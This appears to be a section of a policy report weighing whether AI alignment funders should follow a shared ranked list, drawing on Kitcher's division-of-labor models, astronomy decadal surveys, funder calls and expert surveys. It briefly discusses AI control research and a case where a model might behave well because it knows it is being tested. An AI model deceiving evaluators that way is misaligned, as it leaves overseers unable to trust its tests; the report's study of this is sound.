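The main argument against having a common list, ranked or not, is that funders who all follow it share its mistakes. If they decide separately, an underrated agenda has several chances to be funded. This argument draws on an older question in the philosophy of science about how researchers should divide themselves among methods when nobody knows which will work.

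### Why researchers should not all use the best method

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study x-ray photographs of it or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that any one chemist is more likely to succeed with x-rays, so they all choose that method, and they have still not found the structure.

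Each chemist has chosen sensibly, but the hundredth person to study the photographs adds almost nothing, and the first few model-builders would have added a lot. In Kitcher's simplest version, the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is:

chance of success = p × (1 – e^(–kn))

Here p is a method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly adding people raises the chance towards p. Suppose p is 60 percent for x-rays and 30 percent for models, and at most one of the two can work. Let k be 0.05, which means that 14 people give a method about half of its maximum chance. If 100 chemists all use x-rays, their chance of finding the structure is just under 60 percent, but if 57 use x-rays and 43 build models, it is 83 percent.

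With these numbers, x-rays would have to be almost 150 times as promising as models before all 100 chemists should use them. But in a community of only ten, everyone should use x-rays, because ten people are too few to exhaust the better method.

Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. If the whole community is barely large enough for one such method, dividing it is a mistake. This may apply to alignment research that requires training large models, where one large grant might produce good work but three small ones might be wasted.

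Alignment agendas can also resemble rival theories, for which Kitcher has a separate model. Suppose a community gains 10 points if everyone works on the true theory and loses 10 if everyone works on the false one. If it splits, it gains 6 points when the research settles which theory is right, and nothing otherwise. With a 50 percent chance of settling the question, splitting is worth 3 points on average. If experts think the favorite has a 55 percent chance of being true, backing it alone is worth 1 point on average (5.5 − 4.5), so the community should split. At 80 percent, backing the favorite alone is worth 6 points, so everyone should work on it. The case for spreading money is therefore much weaker if one agenda is clearly ahead.

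### From divided effort to separate funders

One planner could order the chemists to split up, so Kitcher's argument for dividing the effort does not yet show that several people should decide. He imagines such a planner, a "philosopher-monarch" who never misjudges a theory. But he also finds that chemists can divide the work without one if they mainly want to win a prize. Those who use a popular method share the credit with more people, so some switch to another. With the numbers above, they would settle at 72 using x-rays and 28 building models, with an 81 percent chance of success, close to the best possible.

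A funder that looks for neglected work behaves much like a chemist leaving a crowded method, though funders don't compete for a prize. A bigger difference is that Kitcher's chemists know the odds of each method, which he admits is an idealisation, while alignment funders don't. Later philosophers have tried to do without this assumption. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, an outline of a research project critical of Kitcher's model, treats research approaches as points on a landscape that scientists learn about only by exploring it. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of several models, traces many of the benefits of dividing the work to differences among researchers. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, adds that a community can't rely on individual incentives alone to divide its work well, because institutions matter too.

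Separate funders can do better than a committee even if each one has worse judgment. Suppose only one of many agendas will work, and a committee has a 30 percent chance of picking it, while three separate funders have a 20 percent chance each. If the funders choose independently, the chance that at least one of them picks the right agenda is 1 – 0.8³, or about 49 percent. The committee could also back three agendas, but it would choose them all in the same discussion, so they would probably share some assumptions. The example assumes that a third of the money is enough for the right agenda to succeed.

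### Why an order of merit does not settle a budget

Suppose one agenda returns 3√x units of benefit on x units of money, a second returns 2√x, and there are ten units to spend. The first is better at every level of funding, so a well-informed committee would rank it first. But each extra unit of money achieves less than the one before, so a funder should move money to the second agenda until the last unit spent on each does equal good.

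| Money for the first agenda | Money for the second | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 6.9 | 3.1 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 11.2 |
| 3.1 | 6.9 | 10.5 |

The best split achieves a fifth more than funding only the first agenda, and an even split is nearly as good. The funder in the last row ranks the two agendas in the wrong order, but still achieves more than one who ranks them correctly and funds only the better one. These curves favor splitting the funding, though. If neither agenda achieved anything with less than eight units, an even split would yield nothing.

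The ranking also doesn't determine the best split. If the second agenda returned 2.9√x, the funder should divide the money about 5.2 to 4.8. If it returned 0.3√x, the division should be 9.9 to 0.1. The ranking is the same in both cases. A committee could publish shares instead of ranks, but it would need to know how each agenda's returns change with funding, and nobody appears to have measured this for alignment. The closest thing is O'Brien and colleagues' rating of what an extra $10 million would achieve, which gives only one point on each agenda's curve.

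Separate funders don't know in advance how quickly returns diminish either, but they can watch the quality of applications and stop when the good ones run out. A committee that ranks agendas once and then disbands gets no such feedback. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to spend about $40 million through its *Request for Proposals* (2025), and allowed for much more if the proposals were good enough. Its staff described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand.

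### Astronomers' shared mistakes

Astronomers have often agreed on views that proved wrong. *On the Benefits of Promoting Diversity of Ideas* (Loeb, 2014) gives ten examples. In the early 1960s, a NASA panel thought the case for an x-ray telescope in space was weak because it expected the telescope to detect mainly flaring stars. X-ray telescopes later detected black holes and clusters of galaxies. For years, the committees that allot telescope time refused searches for giant planets close to their stars because Jupiter is far from the Sun. The first planets astronomers found around ordinary stars were giant planets in close orbits. David Jewitt could get neither money nor telescope time to look for small bodies in the outer solar system, so he used what he had received for other projects, and he and Jane Luu found one in 1992.

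Loeb wants funding agencies and telescope committees to set aside 10 to 20 percent of their resources for risky work. In *How to Nurture Scientific Discoveries Despite Their Unpredictable Nature*, Loeb (2012) had suggested about 20 percent for research without set goals, and accepted that projects with definite goals should remain the agencies' main business. A ranked list with a share reserved for such research would satisfy him. His examples are also weaker evidence than they seem, because he chose cases in which the experts were wrong. He concedes that many novel ideas in astronomy failed, but doesn't count how often committees were right to reject them.

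His oldest example makes a better case for separate funders. In 1908 Edward Pickering, who directed the Harvard College Observatory, wrote that telescopes seemed to have nearly reached their useful limit in size. George Ellery Hale was already raising money for a bigger one, and Hooker and Carnegie provided it. The 100-inch telescope was complete by 1917, and Hubble and Humason used it to discover that the universe is expanding. If Hale's donors had followed a list by Pickering, they would probably have paid for something else.

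A committee can also become narrower over time. Elvis (2016), in *The Crisis in Astrophysics and Planetary Science*, warns of "single viewpoint failure" in a field that depends on one big telescope. The people who allot its time tend to be those who won time before, and they favor the subjects they know. He doubts that Hubble or Spitzer would have pioneered the search for planets around other stars, which small teams began with cheaper telescopes. Still, he wants to write this lesson into the decadal survey's instructions, not abolish the survey. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) also keeps peer review, but recommends more chances to observe, because reviewers become cautious when too many people compete for too little telescope time. Having several alignment funders would likewise give researchers with risky projects more places to apply.

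### How three funders choose their subjects

Open Philanthropy's staff chose the 21 research areas in their 2025 call for proposals with help from unnamed "technical advisors". MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for a fellowship with the same team, says that writing one section of such a call usually takes a long literature review and the opinions of many outsiders. The staff starred eight favorite areas and put a dagger beside three for which they would set a high bar, so the list is a rough ranking in three tiers. They wrote that it favored subjects their evaluators knew and was not a list of the objectively most important research. Applicants could propose work outside the list, but it would have lower priority. When the staff shared their guide to the areas on an alignment forum, they also asked readers to comment on the priorities.

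Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) gives two reasons for placing a dagger beside conceptual research, including work on the nature of agency. It says that the subject had attracted more interest than its tractability justified, and that the staff "may lack the expertise" to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. Another funder might well share the first reason, but a funder with different specialists could ignore the second. A list for the whole field that copied the dagger would count one team's possible lack of expertise against the research itself.

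Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) names no authors but drew on advice from experts in universities, industry and nonprofits. It aims to explain and forecast misalignment, to develop tests and remedies that still work in new conditions, and to oversee AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors or that interact in groups. Applicants may depart from the listed questions if their work serves the same scientific purpose, but the exclusions are stricter. Schmidt Sciences won't pay for searches for jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) unless the work advances the basic science of robustness, and it sends projects purely on interpretability to a separate program. Staff and outside reviewers judge proposals using criteria that include fit with the agenda.

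The UK government's fund began in 2025 and supported more than 60 projects in its first round, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. UK AISI chose areas because it thought the AI safety community underrated them, and it arranged its questions by academic discipline to attract people from other fields. *Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)* (Stastny, Korbak and colleagues, 2025) is the part on control, or ways to stop a misaligned system from doing harm. Seven outside advisers guide the fund's research focus. Two of them, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, stress methods with provable guarantees. Applicants can also propose work on other problems, and UK AISI suggests looking for ideas in the agendas of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that specialises in control.

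The differences among these lists have been useful. One criticism of Open Philanthropy's call was that it focused mostly on testing models and too little on building systems that do what their developers intend, for example by training them with scalable oversight. UK AISI's agenda, published later that year, included many questions on scalable oversight, and Schmidt Sciences included this kind of training under its third aim in 2026. Researchers whose work did not fit the first call well did not have to wait for a committee to reconsider its priorities.

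Separate funders still leave gaps. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a later call for people to start new AI safety initiatives, refers to "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". A funder can withdraw and leave its area without support, and UK AISI thought it unlikely that it would run a similar program in 2026. New funders may not fill the most important gaps either. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models that anyone can download. The company calls its list of subjects "non-exhaustive on purpose", but the credits are for its own service, so commercial interest presumably influenced what it chose to fund.

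### Whether separate funders are really separate

The case for several funders weakens if they all take advice from the same people. Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and OpenAI all help to pay for the Alignment Project. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences also manages the joint call on interacting AI agents with ARIA, another backer of the project. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, is one of the seven advisers UK AISI names, and is presumably the "Buck" credited as an author on its section on control. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood. All three funders' lists include tests of control methods, but the lists alone don't show whether a few well-connected people persuaded everyone or each funder saw for itself that the work was good.

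The funders' wealth may also depend on the same industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that some major donors have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a fall in the industry's value could make them cut grants at the same time.

In the earlier example, if shared advisers lead the three funders to the same agenda half the time, the chance that at least one picks the right agenda falls from 49 percent to 34 percent, only slightly above the committee's 30 percent. If this happens more than about two-thirds of the time, the committee does better.

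Defenders of separate funding can reply that a common list would make the copying worse. Every funder would have the same advice, and a grantmaker who ignored it would have to explain why. At present, Schmidt Sciences can exclude most jailbreak hunting while Open Philanthropy marks a version of it with a star, and neither has to justify its choice to the other. Joel Parriott used low ranks to turn away lobbyists, which suggests how easily funders could use a respected list to refuse people.

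The reply is weaker if funders treat the list as one opinion among several. A committee with members from outside the usual circle could reduce copying by pointing out that three funders were relying on the same advisers. But funders could discover that themselves by publishing their advisers' names and, with applicants' consent, the proposals they rejected. Open Philanthropy has already directed applicants to other funders' calls, including those of Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI. If it also forwarded proposals its staff felt unqualified to judge, a funder with the right specialists could consider them without anyone having to agree on a list.

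## Whether alignment researchers agree enough for a ranking to be informative

Funders have reason to follow a shared list only if the experts behind it know more together than each funder knows alone. Agreement among experts doesn't prove this, since astronomers have sometimes agreed and been wrong. But if a second group of experts would produce a very different list, funders have little reason to follow the first. The most detailed evidence on alignment comes from the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues, which covers the wider field of AI reliability and security. Its results are good enough to sort research areas into rough tiers, but not to rank them individually.

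### How the survey worked

O'Brien and colleagues divided the subject into 20 categories and 105 areas, then revised the list with help from about 15 experts. They invited 515 researchers to rate the areas, mostly people whose papers they had picked as examples of work in each one. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people rated at least one area, a response rate of about 10 percent. Roughly half were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government.

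Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that resolving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million of extra investment over the next two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements" on those challenges. The promise score is the product of the two average ratings.

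| Place | Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models deceive, scheme, persuade people or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
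| 4 | Tracking what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 74 | Why very large networks still generalise well | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | The geometry of the training problem | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Because of the survey's wording, a researcher who strongly agrees that two areas would each reduce the risk significantly gives both a 5, even if they believe one would do ten times as much good. The case for ranking depends on such large differences, which the survey could not record. The two-year limit also counts against slow research, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge.

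The table ends at 76 because the other 29 areas received two or fewer ratings on at least one question. These include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models, as well as tests of whether AI can do AI research, a subject close to one of the 2026 Singapore document's priorities on loss of control. A funder who saw only the ranking could easily mistake a shortage of respondents for a low opinion of the work. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions missing from the original list.

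### How much the order depends on a few people

Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, its average importance would have been 4.33 and its score 18.42 (4.33 × 4.25), which would have put it sixth. One respondent was seriously worried that research in this area, on how abilities emerge, could also help developers build more powerful systems. Neither question covered that kind of harm.

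Places in the middle of the table are less certain still. Pluralistic value alignment, which means designing AI to serve people with different values, came 19th. Four people rated it, and it averaged 4 on both questions, for a score of 16. Suppose that individual ratings typically fall about one point from the average. With four ratings, the standard error of each average (roughly, how far it would move if different people had answered) is 1/√4, or 0.5. If the errors on the two questions are independent, the standard error of the score is:

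√((4 × 0.5)² + (4 × 0.5)²) ≈ 2.8

A score 2.8 points higher would have put the area 6th, and one 2.8 points lower would have put it 43rd.

The sixth-place ranking is much more certain than the first-place one. Sixteen people rated the sixth-place area, research on detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has yet measured, and they largely agreed. The same calculation with their actual ratings gives a standard error of about 0.8.

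Small changes in the rules also affect which areas make the list. O'Brien and colleagues describe their 15 most promising areas as averaging at least 4 on both questions, but two of them fall short on tractability. Exactly 15 areas in the full results meet the rule, and applying it would replace those two with pluralistic value alignment and an area on transparency and communication protocols.

Some problems would remain even with a bigger sample. The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, or about ten each, enough to cover roughly two of the 20 categories. Few of them can have compared tests for biological weapons with, say, decision theory. The ranking therefore depends on specialists in different subjects rating equally strictly. The survey also asked respondents to rate areas they knew well, so they may have favored their own work. All but one rated at least one area 4 or higher on both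 questions. O'Brien and colleagues interpret this as broad optimism about the field, but it could also mean that researchers think well of the subjects they chose.

A much larger study of AI risks shows how much a ranking can depend on who rates each risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks. The experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about, and everyone chose three main concerns from the whole list. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but 8th among the concerns. The five risks that specialists rated most severe were only 0.05 apart on a five-point scale, so even a large panel may not produce a clear order.

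### Where the experts agreed and where they split

Averaging can also hide disagreement on a single question. If four experts all rate one area 3 for importance and rate another 5, 5, 1 and 1, both areas average 3, but a funder should treat them differently. Nobody expects much from the first area. Half the experts think the second is vital, so it is worth finding out whether they are right.

Suppose the funder could instead support work that everyone rates 3.5, and that a cheap experiment would show which pair of experts was right about the disputed area. Without the experiment, the funder should choose the work rated 3.5. With it, the funder has an even chance of learning that the disputed area deserves a 5, and can otherwise fall back on the work rated 3.5, for an average of 4.25. The same experiment would be wasted on the area that everyone rated 3.

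The survey found something similar for verifiable architectures, which are AI designs whose behavior people can check by mathematical proof. Twelve people rated the area's importance, with an average of 3.92 and a variance, a measure of spread, of 2.63. Only two sets of ratings fit those figures: seven 5s, two 4s, a 2 and two 1s, or eight 5s, three 2s and a 1. Neither set includes a 3. The figures for tractability fit only one set: five 5s, a 4, two 3s, a 2 and three 1s. The variances for the two questions average 2.80, the highest in the survey.

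The next highest, at 2.56, was for feature and circuit analysis, a branch of interpretability that looks for concepts inside a model and traces how the model combines them. Its average importance rating was 3.43, but the published figures again show that none of its seven raters chose 3. These two areas ranked 45th and 60th, which hides the fact that some respondents gave each of them top marks.

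By contrast, the five areas with the least disagreement all ranked in the top 15, with combined variances from 0.29 to 0.47. O'Brien and colleagues note that all five involve evaluation, monitoring or detection, and that such work tends to have well-defined goals. Researchers probably also agree on it because it is useful to people with opposite expectations. A good test for deception would help both those who think AI systems will deceive their developers and those who want to show that they won't. A provably safe design, however, is worth the effort only if simpler methods will fail, and researchers disagree about whether they will.

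The survey also suggests that a committee should be careful about how broadly it defines an agenda. Experts agreed about checking whether interpretability methods are reliable, which ranked 13th, but disagreed about feature and circuit analysis. A single rank for "interpretability" would combine the two and not accurately reflect expert opinion on either.

### Different estimates and different problems

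Researchers sometimes disagree about the size of a single quantity, such as the share of a model's hidden flaws that a new test will catch. If their errors are independent and one person's guess is typically wrong by σ, the average of n guesses is typically wrong by σ/√n, so averaging sixteen guesses cuts the typical error to a quarter of one person's. Averaging doesn't remove an error they all share, but evidence can help correct it. Arb Research lists a report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding features inside models, after getting negative results with them on practical tasks.

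Researchers also disagree about what the problem is. According to Arb Research, iterative alignment, the ordinary training that developers use to improve a model's behavior, assumes that current models are not very dangerous, that progress will be fairly smooth, and that deception is hard for a model that has not practised it. Control researchers, such as Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, design safeguards for a model that is already misaligned and is trying to get around them. They are planning for the worst case and need not think it likely, but how much a funder should spend on their work depends a good deal on how likely it is.

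Suppose half a panel expects future models to be easy to correct, and rates better training 5 and control 2. The other half expects models to resist correction, and gives the opposite ratings. Both agendas average 3.5. If everyone rates a third agenda 4, it ranks first, although it is nobody's first choice. A cautious funder might accept it as a compromise. But the averages don't show that the best choice depends on whether future models will resist correction, and surveying another hundred people would make the averages more precise without settling that.

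Published estimates of the danger differ by even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of AI experts, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. The average of their estimates is about 50 percent, which neither would accept. LeCun is a critic of such fears, not an alignment researcher, so this pair exaggerates the division within the field. Still, Arb Research reports that the leaders of five AI companies have given figures from about zero to 25 percent, and those companies fund much of the field's research.

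Field's survey received 111 responses, mostly from academics, and found two clusters of opinion: one group sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other expects it to act as an agent with its own drives. Only about a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came through a single fellowship program in Cambridge, so their answers are a rough guide. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the claim that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 2.93 for academics. They averaged 2.57, much closer to the middle, on whether future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. If this pattern holds more widely, safety researchers agree that there is a danger but are less sure what kind of system will cause it. However, an average of 2.57 could reflect either general uncertainty or a split between two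 firm camps.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which compares arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on a podcast, concludes that disputes about AI risk are mainly about causes and predictions. They also involve different ideas of what intelligence and control are. Saeri and colleagues judged that their experts disagreed about who is responsible for AI risks largely for moral reasons, and about who is exposed to those risks largely for factual ones. Each funder could apply its own values to a moral disagreement. Evidence could in principle settle disputes about predictions, but much of it will arrive only when the systems in question exist, which may be too late to decide what research to fund.

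### What alignment researchers think of their own field

The most relevant survey of alignment researchers is an older one, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), which had about 125 respondents. The three work at AE Studio, a company with its own alignment agenda, and they recruited most respondents through online forums. Around 60 percent of respondents had been in the field for less than two years, but 18 percent were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation.

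These researchers were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, less hopeful about plans to have AI systems solve alignment, and least hopeful about theoretical work. O'Brien and colleagues found broadly the same pattern a year later, with decision theory ranked 53rd and embedded agency, the study of how a system can reason about a world that includes itself, ranked 59th. Some people may have answered both surveys, but the questions and recruitment methods differed, so the similarity is reasonable evidence that the field shares a rough order of preference.

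That agreement about which agendas are most promising may not help a funder much. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that the same respondents generally did not think current research was on track to solve alignment, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. They also accurately predicted what their colleagues would favor, so people in the field would learn little from a ranking based on a poll.

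AE Studio suspects that evaluations and interpretability are popular because researchers can quickly make visible, measurable progress on them. The company has an interest in saying so, since it works on neglected approaches that its respondents would probably have ranked near the bottom. But the later survey's limits of $10 million and two years would have favored the same kind of work. Two surveys that both favor quick results could agree even if alignment most needs something else.

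In written comments, respondents complained of poor coordination and no consensus on research strategy. They also worried that the field had no objective way to measure whether research had made a difference. Some described the field as small, insular and too heavily influenced by a few leading thinkers. If they are right, agreement between researchers is weaker evidence than the number who agree suggests, because their views are not fully independent.

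### Whether astronomers agree any better

That last complaint reflects the main difference from astronomy. Planet hunters and x-ray astronomers wanted Astro2020 to recommend different telescopes, but they would largely agree on whether each one had worked. If the 6-metre telescope examines the atmospheres of 25 potentially habitable planets, even astronomers who would still have preferred Lynx will have to admit that it did.

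Alignment researchers often disagree about what a good result means. If a model behaves well in every test, a researcher who trusts the tests sees a success, while one who expects deception would predict the same result from a misaligned model that knew it was being tested. Apollo Research's trouble with Claude Opus 4.6, described earlier, shows that the second reading is a practical concern. Until researchers have a test that both sides accept, a committee can't settle their dispute by comparing the agendas' records.

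Supporters of an alignment survey can reply that astronomers seem united partly because committees have made them settle their differences for 60 years. Bahcall's committee reached a unanimous ranking, and members of an earlier committee that had given Hubble a low priority later united to defend the telescope. Alignment researchers have never had to produce a joint ranking that funders would act on, so nobody knows how much closer to agreement the process would bring them.

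Astronomy's decadal surveys are a good precedent where alignment researchers disagree about what matters most. Astronomers found a way to choose even though no observation can show that planets are more interesting than black holes. The precedent is less convincing where researchers expect different things from future AI systems, because committee members don't make a prediction more accurate by compromising on it.

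Discussion could still clear up some misunderstandings. In Field's survey, 63 percent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Those least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. But discussion would help less on a committee of specialists, who already know the arguments. According to *Why They Disagree*, an earlier project had small groups of opposing experts discuss AI risk for months, and their views barely converged. That project was about the size of the risk, though, and people who disagree about that may still agree that an experiment is worth funding.

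### What would settle the question

A survey that collected more ratings of fewer areas could show whether a ranking is worth attempting. On the same assumptions as before, 32 ratings of an area would reduce the standard error of its score from 2.8 to about 1, which is enough to tell strong areas from weak ones. A list of 30 areas would need 960 ratings, or 96 people rating ten areas each. That is realistic, since Berg and colleagues had about 125 respondents. Ranking the areas in exact order is probably impractical, because neighbouring areas in the 2025 ranking are about 0.22 points apart on average, and a standard error that small would take more than 600 ratings of each area.

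The organisers should also assign respondents some areas at random, so that they rate work outside their own specialty. O'Brien and colleagues suggest recording each respondent's field, which would show how much respondents favour their own.

Respondents should then have a chance to change their minds. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and answer again. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. They say the method can remove disagreement caused by misunderstood definitions, but "exposes rather than resolves" some deeper differences. They propose a similar study of how well different measures against AI risks would work, which would be much closer to what alignment funders need than a ranking of the risks.

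An alignment version could use two panels that do not see each other's answers. If both put mostly the same areas in their top third, and opinions on disputed areas such as verifiable architectures converged between rounds, a committee's ranking would probably be informative. If the panels produced very different lists, the ranking would mainly reflect who was invited.

The survey should also ask each person how likely they think it is that advanced models will deceive their developers, and how they would rate each area first assuming that models will do this and then assuming that they won't. People who disagree about the likelihood might give similar ratings under the same assumption. If so, a committee could publish one ranking for each assumption, and funders could choose between them based on how likely they think deception is.

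## Whether a ranking can keep up with AI progress

A ranking is already out of date on the day it comes out, because a committee has to gather its evidence before it can write. If it gathers the evidence P years before publication, and funders use the list for L years, then over that period:

average age of the evidence = P + L/2

If a survey takes two years to prepare and lasts ten, its evidence is seven years old on average and twelve years old when the next survey replaces it. For a list that takes six months to prepare and lasts one year, the average age is one year. Most of the difference comes from how long each list lasts. A committee that cut its preparation from two years to one but still published once a decade would lower the average only to six years.

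Old evidence does little harm in a field that changes slowly. If 5 percent of the sound entries on a list go out of date each year, 70 percent are still sound after seven years (0.95⁷). If 30 percent go out of date each year, 70 percent are still sound after one year and 8 percent after seven.

Nobody has measured that rate for alignment, but people have measured how fast AI itself is changing. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent. Anthropic also estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August,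 up from less than 1 percent in February.

Research priorities need not change as fast as AI does. Tests for deception ranked near the top of the 2025 expert survey, and more capable models have made them more useful. But a list can quickly become outdated. O'Brien and colleagues published the survey in May 2025, about two months after the last response, and they could already name problems that had emerged too late to be included. One involved reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had released its R1 reasoning model in January, while the survey was still open.

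The survey also did not score tests of whether AI can do AI research, one of the subjects that has changed most. Just over a year later, the 2026 Singapore list included the automation of AI research among its priorities.

### A twenty-year roadmap from 2019

The AI research roadmap sponsored by the Computing Community Consortium is a useful test because enough time has passed to check it. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) sets out the conclusions of 91 researchers from 41 academic institutions and nine industry organisations. Gil was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, and Selman was its president-elect. The roadmap's workshops ran from November 2018 to January 2019, and more than 500 people attended its town hall.

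The roadmap has three unranked priorities. "Integrated intelligence" means combining separate abilities, such as planning and memory, in one system. "Meaningful interaction" covers working with people, and "self-aware learning" means building systems that know the limits of what they have learned. Most topics have a goal for 2040 and milestones, typically after five, ten and 15 years. Its main recommendation to funders is a national infrastructure of shared data, software and research centres, with centres funded for a decade at a time. By the formula above, nine months of preparation and a 20-year life give an average age of almost eleven years.

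Some of the dates were much too cautious. Gil and Selman expected AI systems to hold an extended conversation on a single topic within five years, and to change topics and return to earlier ones within 15, or by about 2034. Chatbots could do both by 2023. Another 15-year milestone was a system that could read a textbook, work through the exercises and prepare new teaching materials, which language models now do routinely. Gil and Selman also wrote that even after 20 years AI would be "far from having general intelligent capabilities".

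The roadmap's choice of methods would have misled a funder more than its dates. For language, it discussed recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, and proposed combining numerical representations of words with symbolic descriptions of meaning. It devoted a long section to open "knowledge repositories", huge collections of facts that machines could reason about. It mentioned attention, the technique central to today's large language models, as a promising way to improve forecasts, using traffic congestion as the example. If the workshops had ranked methods, knowledge repositories might well have ranked above the approach that soon overtook them.

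The participants were experts in the field. Fei-Fei Li, whose image database helped start the boom in neural networks, co-led one of the workshops. Better experts would probably not have prevented these mistakes.

The roadmap's account of the problems has aged much better. It called for systems that recognise when they are uncertain, explain their decisions and let users correct them. Researchers still want all three, but the roadmap's dates for them were too optimistic. Gil and Selman expected systems to give concise, understandable explanations of machine-learning algorithms within five years, and interpretability researchers are still working on it. The roadmap also warned that universities lacked the data and computing power that companies had. Six years later, O'Brien and colleagues were still recommending subsidised access to leading models for outside researchers.

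One roadmap cannot prove a general rule, and hindsight makes it easy to find entries that look wise or foolish. But the pattern makes sense, because a new invention can make a method obsolete within months while the problem the method was meant to solve remains.

### How astronomers adjust between surveys

Astronomers' main tool for correcting a ten-year plan is the midterm assessment. The one for Astro2020 is under way, about five years after the survey. The National Academies describe its purpose as reviewing progress towards the survey's scientific priorities and recommended investments, so it mainly checks whether agencies are following the plan, and less whether the plan is still right. It can settle questions the survey deliberately left open, such as whether the x-ray or the far-infrared telescope should go first. Standing committees of the Academies also monitor the agencies between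 surveys.

The 2010 survey had recommended a faster process, in which an independent committee would report every year to the agencies and the White House and advise them at the decision points named in the survey. According to the National Academies' *The Next Decadal Survey of Astronomy and Astrophysics* (2016), a chapter of the previous midterm assessment, this committee "did not fully come to fruition". An existing committee and several one-off panels did parts of the job, but the agencies had not asked for annual reports. An alignment survey that relied on yearly updates would need to secure the money and people for them before publishing its first list.

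Decision rules have had mixed results too. The sponsors of the 2010 survey were the first in space science to ask for them, but budgets then became so tight that agencies could not carry out the full program even with the rules. The midterm committee recommended that future surveys include instructions for reordering their priorities if budgets differ greatly from the forecast.

An alignment committee could agree in advance to revisit its ranking when a measure of AI progress reaches a set level. For example, it might reconsider its ranking of oversight research once AI led a quarter of the research at any major developer. If a committee had written that rule in February 2026, when the share at Anthropic was below 1 percent, it would have had to meet again by September. This would have worked only if the members were still available. A committee can also write such a rule only for a change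 that it has thought of and that someone is measuring.

The surveys are not getting quicker either. The 2010 survey used nine panels, and the midterm committee found it more complex and time-consuming than earlier surveys. The committee suggested that the next survey consider a smaller, nimbler committee, and that the Academies gather existing advisory reports in advance to avoid repeating studies. Astro2020 had three fewer committee members but used 13 panels. Almost three years passed between its first white papers and its publication, so if funders use it for ten years, that evidence will be almost eight years old on average over that period.

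### Roman's new mirror

The Roman telescope shows that a ranked project can change substantially without a new survey. The 2010 committee had in mind a telescope with a mirror about 1.5 metres wide. In 2012 the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites, unexpectedly gave NASA two unused telescopes with 2.4-metre mirrors, the same size as Hubble's. NASA redesigned the mission around one of them and added an instrument for blocking starlight so that astronomers could try to photograph planets directly.

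NASA could accept the gift because the survey had ranked a telescope for certain scientific purposes, such as studying dark energy and searching for planets. A larger mirror served those purposes better. If the committee had ranked a particular mirror, NASA would have had to choose between following the ranking and building the better telescope. An alignment committee could likewise rank "detecting hidden aims in models" and leave researchers free to change their methods.

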